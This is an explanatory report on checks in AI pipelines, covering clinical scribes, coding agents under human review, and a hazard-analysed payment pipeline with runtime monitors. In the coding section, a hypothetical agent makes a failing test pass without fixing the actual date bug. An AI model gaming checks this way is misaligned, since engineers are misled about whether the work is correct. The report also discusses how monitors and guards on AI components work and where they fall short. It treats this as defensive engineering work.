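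*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* timed simulated primary-care visits. Documentation took 36.3% of the visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits were not significantly shorter. *For the record* cites another simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, which adds up to an hour and a half a day at 20 patients. A clinic that fills the saved time with extra appointments leaves clinicians less time to find errors in the drafts.

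The Lukac trial provides good evidence that AI scribes have a real benefit in reducing workload, but much less evidence about their safety. Although it covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, Fox and colleagues report that it measured errors by asking physicians about them and that nobody audited the notes.

### Tracing a sentence back to the conversation

A doctor who doubts a line in the draft should be able to click on it and hear the few seconds of audio it came from. Some products offer something similar, such as Abridge, which advertises links from the note to the matching part of the conversation. But *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, citing Gerke and Simon, reports that there is no harmonised standard for how vendors handle audio, transcripts and notes, so whether a recording still exists a month later depends on the vendor and the hospital. The paper recommends a time stamp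 on every turn of speech, a label for each speaker, and published error rates for speech recognition, mainly so that hospitals can audit clinical reasoning. The same time stamps would let a clinician check a sentence before signing the note.

The link should play the audio, since a transcript may contain the same mistake as the note. Links don't help clinicians find omissions, because omitted information has no sentence to click on. A program could mark passages of the conversation that have no counterpart in the note, but this seems harder to automate than checking the statements that are in the note. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries, but their companion paper is titled *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

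Keeping recordings puts patients' privacy at risk, because they contain everything a patient told a doctor in confidence. Deleting them after a few weeks would reduce that risk and still allow checks at signing and for a short time afterwards, but a patient who discovers a wrong diagnosis in the record a year later would have no recording to check it against.

### Which stage an edit should reach

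A clinician's edits could be the scribe's main source of feedback, since they produce a draft and a corrected version without anybody having to fill in a form. How much of this reaches the developer, and how much comes back to the hospital, varies. At Davis, the vendor calculated how much each physician had edited, but because of technical problems it could supply figures for individual notes in only 960 of 7,545 cases.

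A clinician's edit doesn't show which stage of the pipeline went wrong. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians in California, who edited because of misheard words, remarks credited to the wrong speaker, overconfident statements, and context that the AI lacked. They also edited to reduce legal risk and to meet billing rules. A misheard drug name should go back to the people who maintain the speech recogniser, and an overconfident statement to those who maintain the drafting model. If context is missing, someone needs to connect the scribe to the patient's record. A developer who uses every edit to retrain the drafting model sends all of this feedback to one stage.

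*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) shows how training an AI scribe on clinicians' edits can do harm. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge. The team analysed 30,000 notes that a commercial scribe had drafted and clinicians had edited, and estimated that more than 45% contained at least one addition or change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might add a lab result that the scribe never received. The edit improves the note, but a model trained on it learns to write down lab results it was never given.

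Clinicians' real edits are private, so the study trained models on simulated ones. Three small open-weight models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from a public database. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to be closer to the summary a clinician had written, and each model trained on the edited versions of its own drafts. All three became better at including the medical terms that clinicians use, so a developer who measured only resemblance to clinicians' notes would have seen an improvement. But on a 1-to-5 scale of factual accuracy, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94, Llama-3.1-8B from 2.92 to 1.95, and Gemma-3-4B from 2.32 to 2.14.

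The remedy was to label every edit and undo the unsupported ones before training. The models then kept much of their gain with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries from ten hospital stays judged the models trained on raw edits less faithful than the untrained ones in 80% of cases. They judged the models trained without unsupported edits at least as faithful as the untrained ones in 90%. Ten stays is a small sample, and the labels matched clinicians' judgments of whether an edit had support in only 78% of cases for one model's drafts. The removed edits are still useful because they show what information the scribe needs access to, such as lab results if clinicians keep adding them.

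### When a missed error counts as approval

Jeong and colleagues did not test what happens to errors that clinicians overlook. Training on signed notes treats the whole note as correct, including every sentence the clinician left unchanged, whether she agreed with it or didn't notice it. The model therefore learns to repeat the errors that clinicians miss, even as it learns to avoid the ones they catch.

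To illustrate the likely effect with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 drafts contain 80 obvious errors and 40 plausible ones, and that clinicians catch 95% of the obvious errors and half of the plausible ones. Suppose also that training removes three quarters of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 120 | 60 |
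| Errors that clinicians correct | 96 | 39 |
| Errors in the signed notes | 24 | 21 |
| Escape rate | 20% | 35% |

Corrections fall by 59%, so the product looks much better, but the number of errors in the signed notes hardly changes. Clinicians could also become less watchful, because people tend to miss failures that have become rare, as the Tempe investigators noted. If clinicians caught only a quarter of the plausible errors, the signed notes would contain 31 errors, more than before the training.

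Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, as a sign of changing vigilance. But fewer edits could mean either better drafts or less careful reading. To tell which, someone who was not at the consultation has to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings while the recordings still exist. At 21 errors per 1,000 notes, a sample of 200 would contain about four errors. That is too few to measure a trend, but enough to start learning which kinds of error clinicians overlook. In the training data, the corrections could replace the sentences that clinicians signed by mistake.

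## AI-written code and the engineer who approves it

Software teams can undo mistakes more easily than clinics can. If a new version of a program causes problems, the team can often restore the old version within minutes, then write an automatic test that every later version has to pass. Few pipelines give their early stages such good feedback. The weak point is the engineer's approval, because AI now writes code faster than engineers can read it.

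### From a task description to a release

In 2026 the usual chain starts with a written task, such as a bug report. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, writes a change to the code. Automatic tests run the changed program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewing model comments on the change, and an engineer approves or rejects it. If she approves, the team merges the change (adds it to the shared code) and releases it, often to a small share of users first. Monitoring software then checks for crashes and failed requests, and can switch users back to the previous version (a rollback).

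Suppose the washing-machine shop asks a coding agent for a program that looks up a purchase date in the sales records and checks whether the warranty has ended. Dates in the records start with the day, but the agent's program reads the month first. An existing test with the date 25/12/2024 fails because there is no 25th month. Within minutes the agent receives the test's name, the input and the error message, and tries again.

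The second attempt may be wrong in a less obvious way. The agent could make the program read the day first only when the first number is above 12. The test would now pass, but 05/11/2024 would still become 11 May. A failing test gives exact feedback about one case, and an agent can make it pass without fixing the underlying mistake. If the agent also writes its own test for 05/11/2024, that test will probably contain the same error and expect 11 May.

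An engineer can use a review comment to explain a failure as well as report it. If the engineer writes "our sales system always puts the day first", the agent can correct every date in one pass. The comment may take hours or days to arrive, and it helps only with this change unless somebody adds the rule to the standing instructions that agents read before each task.

Rollback comes last and gives the least information. A program that misreads dates doesn't crash, so crash monitoring would miss the error. If the shop also tracked the share of claims it refuses, a jump after the release could trigger a rollback. That would protect the next customers, but it would show only that something in the release had raised refusals. An engineer would still have to find the cause and add a test requiring 05/11/2024 to be read as 5 November. After that, an agent that made the same mistake would get an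 error message within minutes, whereas the shop's first complaint took three weeks to arrive.

Rollback is also safe only if the old version is. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that some patches for security flaws found by AI have caused system failures. A team that rolls back such a patch ends the outage but reopens the flaw.

### Tests that reject correct code

Some of the best evidence on how tests go wrong comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the change, while the rest already pass and should keep passing.

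OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the ones they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

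In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour that the task did not describe. The original fix for one maths library dealt with three separate issues, and its tests covered all three, but the model's task described only one.

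OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, so 59.4% is not the error rate of tests in general. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 in this way. The research organisation Epoch AI put the share lower, at 5% to 10%. These flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed each problem to remove them before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

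Narrow tests are less of a problem in a working pipeline because the agent can usually read them. The agent would see the missing name, add a function called `get_annotation`, and lose only a few minutes. A test that is too wide could do more harm because, to pass it, the agent might alter code that nobody wanted changed.

### Tests that pass code an engineer would refuse

Tests also let through code that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

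The maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Because engineers' verdicts vary, some of the rejected AI changes were probably good enough to merge.

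The maintainers refused changes mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other parts of the program, or were badly written. The tests should have caught the changes that did not work, but they were never meant to judge whether code is clear or follows a project's style. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions is therefore partly a failure of the tests and partly a result of engineers checking for more than tests can.

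The agents in this study had one attempt each and received no comments, so the study shows what an engineer would get from a pipeline that sends no feedback to its agents. METR expects that better prompts and feedback would solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

METR also asked maintainers to review 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one of the 27. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether the particular changes that failed were correct. A flawed test doesn't show up in METR's count if the agent's code was wrong anyway.

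This difference matters more as agents improve. Suppose a set of tests rejects every wrong change and 10% of the correct ones. If an agent gets 20 of 100 changes right, the tests reject 80 wrong changes and two correct ones, so about 2% of the rejections are mistakes. If a better agent gets 90 right, the same tests reject ten wrong changes and nine correct ones, so almost half of the rejections are mistakes. A failure is then much weaker evidence that the code is wrong, so a team with a strong agent should sometimes have an engineer check the failing test as well as the code.

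### Seven minutes for each change

Suppose an engineer has 300 minutes a day to review 20 changes, or 15 minutes for each. If her colleagues start producing 2.09 times as many, she has about 42 changes to review and about seven minutes for each.

The 2.09 comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was writing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. Not all of that increase came from AI, which raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.46 in the paper's main estimate. The company was also a favourable case, with no limits on AI tool spending.

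The number of people reviewing code at the company grew too, so the load on each reviewer rose by a factor of 2.0, not 2.09. In the example above, that would leave 7.5 minutes for each change. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the time for each line would fall from about 26 seconds to about seven. The example's 20 changes a day is an invented figure, and far more than most of these developers would have had to review.

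The company shifted most of the extra review work to AI reviewers, and engineers read a smaller share of the changes.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50% | 47% |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11% | 32% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The middle two rows follow from the study's figures by subtraction. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. As with the clinical notes that physicians signed unchanged, the records don't show how carefully she read what she approved.

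Because the company was also producing 3.1 times as many changes in total, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The AI reviewers could make up for some of the missing human review, but they may make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the code.

Comments also took longer to arrive. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that received a comment from a person took about 63 hours or more from start to finish. That threshold reached 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved, but mainly because fewer changes waited for a full review.

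*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviews in the open-source projects of 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and this share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI authorship, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

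He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go out without a person's review. In the example, if 30 of the 42 changes are low-risk, such as a new colour on a web page, the engineer can spend 25 minutes on each of the other 12, more than she had at the start. She could also read two of the 30, chosen at random, and still have 21 minutes for each change she reads. The sorting should follow a fixed rule, such as sending her every change to the warranty calculation or the tests. If the agent sorted its own changes, one it had misunderstood could easily skip review.

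### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of changes that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because reverts would probably have jumped if many of the unread changes had been badly broken.

The merge rate is weaker evidence, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code. The revert rate stayed nearly the same, but with 3.1 times as many changes, the company would have had almost three times as many reverts, so its customers may have seen more faulty releases than before.

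A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of them. If the number of faulty changes later rises to 60 and the team notices only a third, it still reverts 20, but the faults left in the program double from 20 to 40. He and colleagues don't report that this happened. A team could notice a smaller share of faults when fewer people have read the code, or the same share if automatic monitoring finds most of them.

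Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The study estimates that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but these figures don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. So He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the week after merging AI-written code. The developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

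That comparison covers only fixes by the same developer, in the same part of the code, within two weeks. Some faults take much longer to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes Microsoft's initial report on a November 2026 outage of its office services. A fix released in July contained a bug that stayed in use for more than three months before a certain kind of load made the servers lock up. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and *When nobody checks the work* (Roda) also notes that nobody has linked it to AI. The case still shows that a serious fault can sit in a program for months without affecting any of the company's short-term measures.

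The study did not trace each revert to the change it undid, so we can't tell from it whether AI-written code needed undoing more often than other code. A company can do this tracing itself by recording, for every revert, rollback and outage, which change was responsible and whether a person had commented on it, approved it without comment or never seen it. After a year it would know whether the unread changes cause more trouble, and it could adjust its rule about which changes people can skip reviewing.

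### Amazon's outages

Amazon had several outages in the winter of 2025–26 that news reports linked to AI tools, though the company disputes much of that account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The newspaper had seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. The phrase was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for.

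Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error and says its systems let the error have a wider impact than it should have.

Even by Amazon's account, the handoff was poor. The engineer received advice based on an old page and may not have known how old the page was. If the tool had shown the page and its last edit date next to the advice, the engineer would have had a reason to check.

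The rule that followed is also disputed. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems.

The company does acknowledge adding a rule after an earlier interruption in December 2025 that affected a single cloud service. According to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and said the same could have happened with any tool. It then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access",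 meaning access to the systems customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

A second approval would have helped with the wiki advice only if the second engineer had known the page was out of date or had checked. Requiring one also doubles the reviewing work for every change the rule covers. An engineer who has seven minutes for each of 42 changes would have about three and a half if every change needed two reviewers and the team had no one to add. Applying the rule only to the most critical systems, as the 90-day programme reportedly did, limits the extra work.

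## Designing the checks from the hazards: a payment pipeline worked through

Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions only after the crash in Tempe, and Amazon began requiring peer review for access to its live systems only after an outage. STPA, Leveson's hazard-analysis method, is meant to find such requirements before anything goes wrong. The analyst starts from the harm a system could do and works back to the checks that would prevent it.

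The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, sets out four steps. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to them (summarised in Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*).

The invented washing-machine shop also has to pay its suppliers. An extractor model reads each invoice and records the supplier, the amount and the date. A matcher model links the record to orders in the shop's purchasing system, and a drafter model writes a payment with an amount, an account number and a date. A check compares the payment with the extractor's record. A clerk then approves or rejects the payment, and the bank software sends approved payments every night.

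An invoice arrives for £4,860. It covers 20 pumps the shop ordered in September for £3,240 and carries forward £1,620 for ten pumps from August, which the shop has already paid for. The extractor records the total correctly. The matcher finds two orders that add up to £4,860 and links both. The drafter writes a payment for that amount, and the check finds that it agrees with the record. The clerk sees two matching orders and a "passed" label. If she approves, the shop pays for ten pumps twice.

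### Losses and hazards

A loss is harm to something that people involved with the system value. The shop could lose money by paying what it doesn't owe, or lose a supplier by not paying what it owes.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Here there are two:

- The bank software holds an approved payment that the shop doesn't owe, or one to the wrong account.
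- A valid invoice passes its due date unpaid.

This list leaves out misread invoices because a misread invoice harms nobody until it leads to a payment, and it is only one of several causes of wrong payments. An analyst who started with the extractor would list reading errors and miss the £4,860 invoice, which the extractor read correctly.

The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. The shop must send only payments it owes, to the right account, and it must pay or dispute every valid invoice by its due date. A shop that never paid anybody would meet the first constraint but break the second, so the analyst has to test every proposed check against both.

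### The control structure and its missing feedback

In STPA, a command is called a control action, and the information that comes back is called feedback. Pipelines fit this scheme awkwardly because most stages pass on information rather than give commands. A workable rule is to count a handoff as a control action if the next stage acts on it without checking it. Under this rule, the payment pipeline has seven control actions.

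| Controller | Control actions | What it learns about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Passes on a record | Nothing |
| Matcher | Links the invoice to orders | Nothing |
| Drafter | Writes a payment | Whether the check returned it |
| Check | Passes or returns a payment | Nothing |
| Clerk | Approves or rejects a payment | Complaints, if somebody forwards them |

The right-hand column is nearly empty, although the shop has the information. The bank statement shows every payment, but it goes to the bookkeeper, who doesn't work with the pipeline. The supplier's next statement would show the shop's £1,620 credit, but it sits in the office post. The person who maintains the models doesn't appear in the table, because nobody has given her a way to hear about mistakes.

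### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller didn't take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continued it for too long or stopped it too soon. For the clerk's approval, the answers might be as follows.

| Problem | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The clerk is on holiday, and a valid payment waits past its due date | Invoice unpaid |
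| Wrongly given | She approves a payment that includes an order the shop has already paid for | Payment not owed |
| Mistimed or out of order | She approves before the goods arrive, and half of them turn out to be missing | Payment not owed |
| Wrong duration | Her approval stays valid after somebody changes the amount | Payment not owed |

Most people would think of the second row without a method. The last row is less obvious because an approval is a single click and seems to have no duration. If the clerk approves a payment on Monday morning and the drafter revises it that afternoon, the bank software may send the revised version under her original approval, and the shop would make a payment that nobody had reviewed.

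The same questions apply to the check. If it crashes, payments may reach the clerk with no label, and she may not notice. If it keeps sending back a correct payment, the invoice can go past its due date, so repeated false rejections can lead to the second hazard.

### The scenarios behind them

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. The handbook groups the causes by whether they involve the controller, the feedback, the path that carries the action, or the controlled process. Causes in each group could lead the shop to pay for something twice.

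The clerk may believe that the check looks at past payments, perhaps because it did before the shop replaced the software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a fatal mistake of this kind. In the 1989 Kegworth air crash, an engine broke and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because it supplied the cabin air on the earlier Boeing 737 models they knew. On their newer model the air came from the left engine, which was the broken one, and 47 people died.

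The feedback may also be inadequate, because the clerk's screen shows the payment, the linked orders and the label, but not what the shop has already paid.

The path can fail even if the clerk decides correctly. For example, she approves a payment of £3,240 once, but the connection to the bank times out and the software sends the payment again. Or she rejects a payment, but the reject button only removes it from her queue, and the bank software still sends it that night because it sends everything labelled "passed".

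Finally, the process can change without the pipeline's involvement. The shop's owner may have paid the invoice by card from his phone.

A more accurate extractor would not prevent any of these hazards. In order, they call for a label that shows what the check compared, a list of past payments on the clerk's screen, a payment number that the bank accepts only once, and a rule that the owner records card payments the same day.

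### What the shop should require

Every handoff should include the invoice itself and, for each amount, a reference to the line it came from. The matcher could then identify £1,620 of the total as a balance carried forward. The drafter should pass on a list of earlier payments for the linked orders, and the clerk should see it next to the invoice. Each payment also needs a version number, so that an approval covers one version and lapses if anything changes.

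The check must not share the models' errors. It currently compares the payment with the extractor's record, so it can find only the drafter's mistakes. A stronger check would be a few lines of code that hold any payment that would bring the total paid to a supplier above the value of the goods received from it. The shop has received pumps worth £4,860 and paid £1,620. Another £4,860 would bring the total paid to £6,480, so the code would hold the payment. The code looks up the supplier by the account number on the payment, and it needs neither the extractor's record nor the matcher's links. Code that checked whether the linked orders had been paid would also work here, but it would check the wrong orders if the matcher's links were wrong.

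The rule has gaps. If the supplier had also delivered £2,000 worth of hoses but not yet invoiced for them, the double payment would fit under the limit, and the code would flag a problem only when the hose invoice arrived. Electricity bills have no deliveries to count, and some suppliers want a deposit before delivery. For those payments the check should report "not checked", because "passed" would mislead the clerk.

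If the clerk does nothing, the payment should stay unpaid. This default guards against a wrong payment but risks a late one as the due date approaches, so the software should escalate unanswered payments before then. With 30 days to pay, it could pass an unanswered payment to a deputy after ten days and alert the manager five days before the deadline. As in the school bus case, one objection should be enough to hold a payment, and releasing it should take more evidence.

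When the clerk rejects a payment, she should give a reason, which determines where the case goes next. If she marks a payment as "already paid", the case should go to the matcher with the relevant line of the invoice. A wrong amount should go to the extractor, and a wrong account number to whoever keeps the supplier records. The corrected case should then go through every later stage again, including the check. If it fails a second time, a person should take over. The software should confirm that it has removed the rejected payment from that night's batch. The person who maintains the models should get a weekly count of rejections by reason, which would soon show that balances carried forward were a recurring problem.

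### A simple monitor with a simple fallback

The goods-received rule is a small example of runtime assurance. A complex component that nobody fully trusts does the work, a monitor checks its output, and a fallback takes over if the output breaks a safety rule. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the monitor and the fallback, which are simple enough to analyse thoroughly.

The arrangement suits machine learning because learned components make too many errors for critical work and are hard to inspect. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards can require critical subsystems to fail less than once in a billion. According to the report, it is essentially impossible to close that gap through statistical learning alone.

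Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace. An AI system flies it, but a conventional navigation system monitors its position, and a conventional guidance system takes control if the aircraft crosses the boundary. The AI can behave badly inside the boundary, but safety doesn't depend on the AI. In the payment pipeline, the goods-received rule is the monitor, and the fallback is to leave the invoice unpaid. If the shop replaced all three models, the limit on what it pays each supplier would still hold, provided its own records were right.

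Text is much harder to monitor this way. An aircraft's position is a few numbers, and so is a payment, but only a person or another language model can judge whether a warranty letter gives the true reason for a refusal. A monitor that relies on a language model can't offer as strong an assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that need no AI from guards that need AI to perceive the situation. In one of their examples, a guard on a model that rewrites text may be unable to detect whether the model is helping somebody with their English or helping a student plagiarise.

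A self-driving car has a similar problem. Simple code can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but only if it is given the positions of the objects around the car, and finding those usually takes machine learning. A cruder guard that brakes for any obstacle avoids the need for machine learning, but it may stop the car too often.

One way round the difficulty is to change the task so that a simple monitor is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so it doesn't have to recognise other traffic. The shop could ask suppliers for one invoice per order, which would have kept the August pumps off the September invoice. For warranty letters, it could use a fixed template with a few fields, such as the purchase date and the rule applied, and have code check those fields against the sales records. The fallback might be a standard letter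 saying that a person will look at the claim. Using a template gives up some of the flexibility the shop wanted from a language model.

A monitor that rarely intervenes is also useful as a gauge. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which are checks on lesser claims that give early warning of trouble. For example, a car that often comes within a metre of pedestrians may have a dirty sensor, even if it has never hit anybody. If the goods-received rule normally stops two payments a week and then stops nine, something upstream has probably changed, and the shop can look for the cause before a wrong payment goes out.

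### From a hazard list to controls in language-model systems

Several groups have used this kind of analysis on systems built around language models. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied it to an app that recommends hiking trails. GPT-4o suggested items for the analysis, and people chose among them. The researchers listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars.

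They then designed controls for three of the hazards. One control was a dashboard for monitoring the app. When they examined it for unsafe actions, they found that nothing ensured anybody would look at it regularly or keep looking once the alerts became tiresome. The payment pipeline's deadline alerts have the same weakness. Theirs is a position paper with one worked example, so it shows that the method produces ideas but not that the resulting app would be safer.

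*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further and turns requirements into rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting, so the agent emails a colleague to move the meeting and mentions the reason. The agent has done what it was asked to do, and no attacker was involved.

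Their remedy sorts actions into four groups. The software always blocks some, such as sending private data to somebody outside the event, and requires others, such as notifying every attendee after a change. It allows a third group without asking, and the rest need the user's confirmation. Software outside the agent would apply the rules, so nothing the agent wrote could override them. For the shop, the software might block payments to accounts missing from the supplier file and require a ledger entry after every payment. If small payments that exactly matched a delivery went through automatically, the clerk would have more time for the others.

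The team tested the idea on a formal model using Alloy, a program that tries every sequence of actions up to a set length. Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify people. The team left the software that would block real actions for future work, and it would depend on correct labels, since a private appointment labeled "public" would pass.

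### Turning the analysis on the tool that does it

A tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses can make dangerous mistakes, such as citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to such a tool. The controllers were the model, the code that checks its output, a component that compares the answers of several models, a gate on exporting reports, and the engineer in charge. One unsafe action they identified was emailing a report while the checks still showed errors.

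If the checks find errors, the gate blocks the PDF and the email, but it always writes a plain version that the engineer can read. The engineer can override the block only by giving a reason, which the tool records. The payment check should work the same way, blocking the instruction to the bank while showing the clerk everything, including the reason for the block.

To avoid missing cases, the tool's code also creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that combination doesn't apply. Another check, which compared models, failed at first because it matched items by their identifiers. It reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller.

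The tool's mean safety score on adversarial prompts rose from 1.03 to 1.85 (n = 20) when the team added 21 principles for writing an analysis to its instructions. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The team had derived the 21 principles, and eight others on matters such as record-keeping, by analysing tools of this kind. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 and all eight others, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

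The recovery result is less impressive than it looks because the tool had the principles in its instructions while it wrote the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues report that an earlier result, in which fuller instructions seemed to make the tool find more hazards in itself, disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. The version with no principles found the most. This suggests that a strong model may find many of these hazards without help. The tests measured the text that the tool writes, not whether the systems it analyses become safer.

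### Railway data with a reviewer for every artefact

The closest published match for the payment pipeline's requirements comes from railways. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), trackside equipment sends trains data such as speed limits and distances, and errors in the data can be dangerous. After a French high-speed train passed through a 100 km/h turnout at 165 km/h in 2019, investigators recommended validating such data with testing and formal proof. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the authors' company, CLEARSY, is using the language model Claude to help write the rules that check the data.

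The model drafts rules in a mathematical language, and a conventional program, the solver, applies them to the track data without the model's involvement. One rule requires two transponders in the same group to be at least five metres apart. Models handle every invoice in the payment pipeline, but this would still be a good way to write the payment monitor. A model could draft the rules, people could review them, and ordinary code could run them.

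The company's plan lists eight kinds of artefact for people to review. For each, it gives the reviewer, the reference to check against, and the faults that lead to rejection. Rejected work goes back for another attempt. A specialist in the mathematical language compares every drafted rule with the European specification clause it represents, and rejects the rule if it covers more or less than the clause. A signalling engineer reviews every test scenario that the model writes, and the railway simulator also has to accept it. If the solver reports a violation, the reviewers first ask whether the fault lies in the data or in the rule. The shop's clerk would need to ask the same question whenever the goods-received rule stopped a payment, because the warehouse may not have recorded the delivery.

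The solver ran 42 rules on a set of track data with planted errors. It found no violations of 28 and reported violations of seven, each of which matched a planted error. The other seven had nothing to check, such as a rule about loops in data with no loops, and the solver reported them separately instead of counting them as passed. Three further rules turned up no violations in one of the simulator's own databases. The review process also caught at least one faulty scenario from the model, a well-formed file that the simulator could not load.

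Coverage is still limited. The project has catalogued 147 rules from the specifications, 43 of which can be checked from the track data it uses. It has written 22 of those so far, along with 60 engineering rules of its own. Lecomte and Germain point out that unwritten rules cannot catch errors. The human review is still under way, and they have not yet published how often reviewers reject the model's work or how long corrections take. The reject-and-redo loop is a sensible plan, but there is little evidence for it so far.

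| Work | Tested | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Nothing beyond one worked example | Whether the controls reduce harm |
| Doshi and colleagues | A formal model of a calendar agent | Software that blocks a real agent's actions |
| Tetteh and colleagues | The text the tool writes | Whether the analysed systems become safer |
| Lecomte and Germain | 42 rules on data with planted errors, three on a simulator database | The human review and the full set of rules |

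### What the analysis leaves out

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. The usual functional-safety process, as the National Academies describe it, includes estimating how likely each hazard is and how bad its consequences would be. Without that step, an analyst can't tell which of two scenarios to spend money on.

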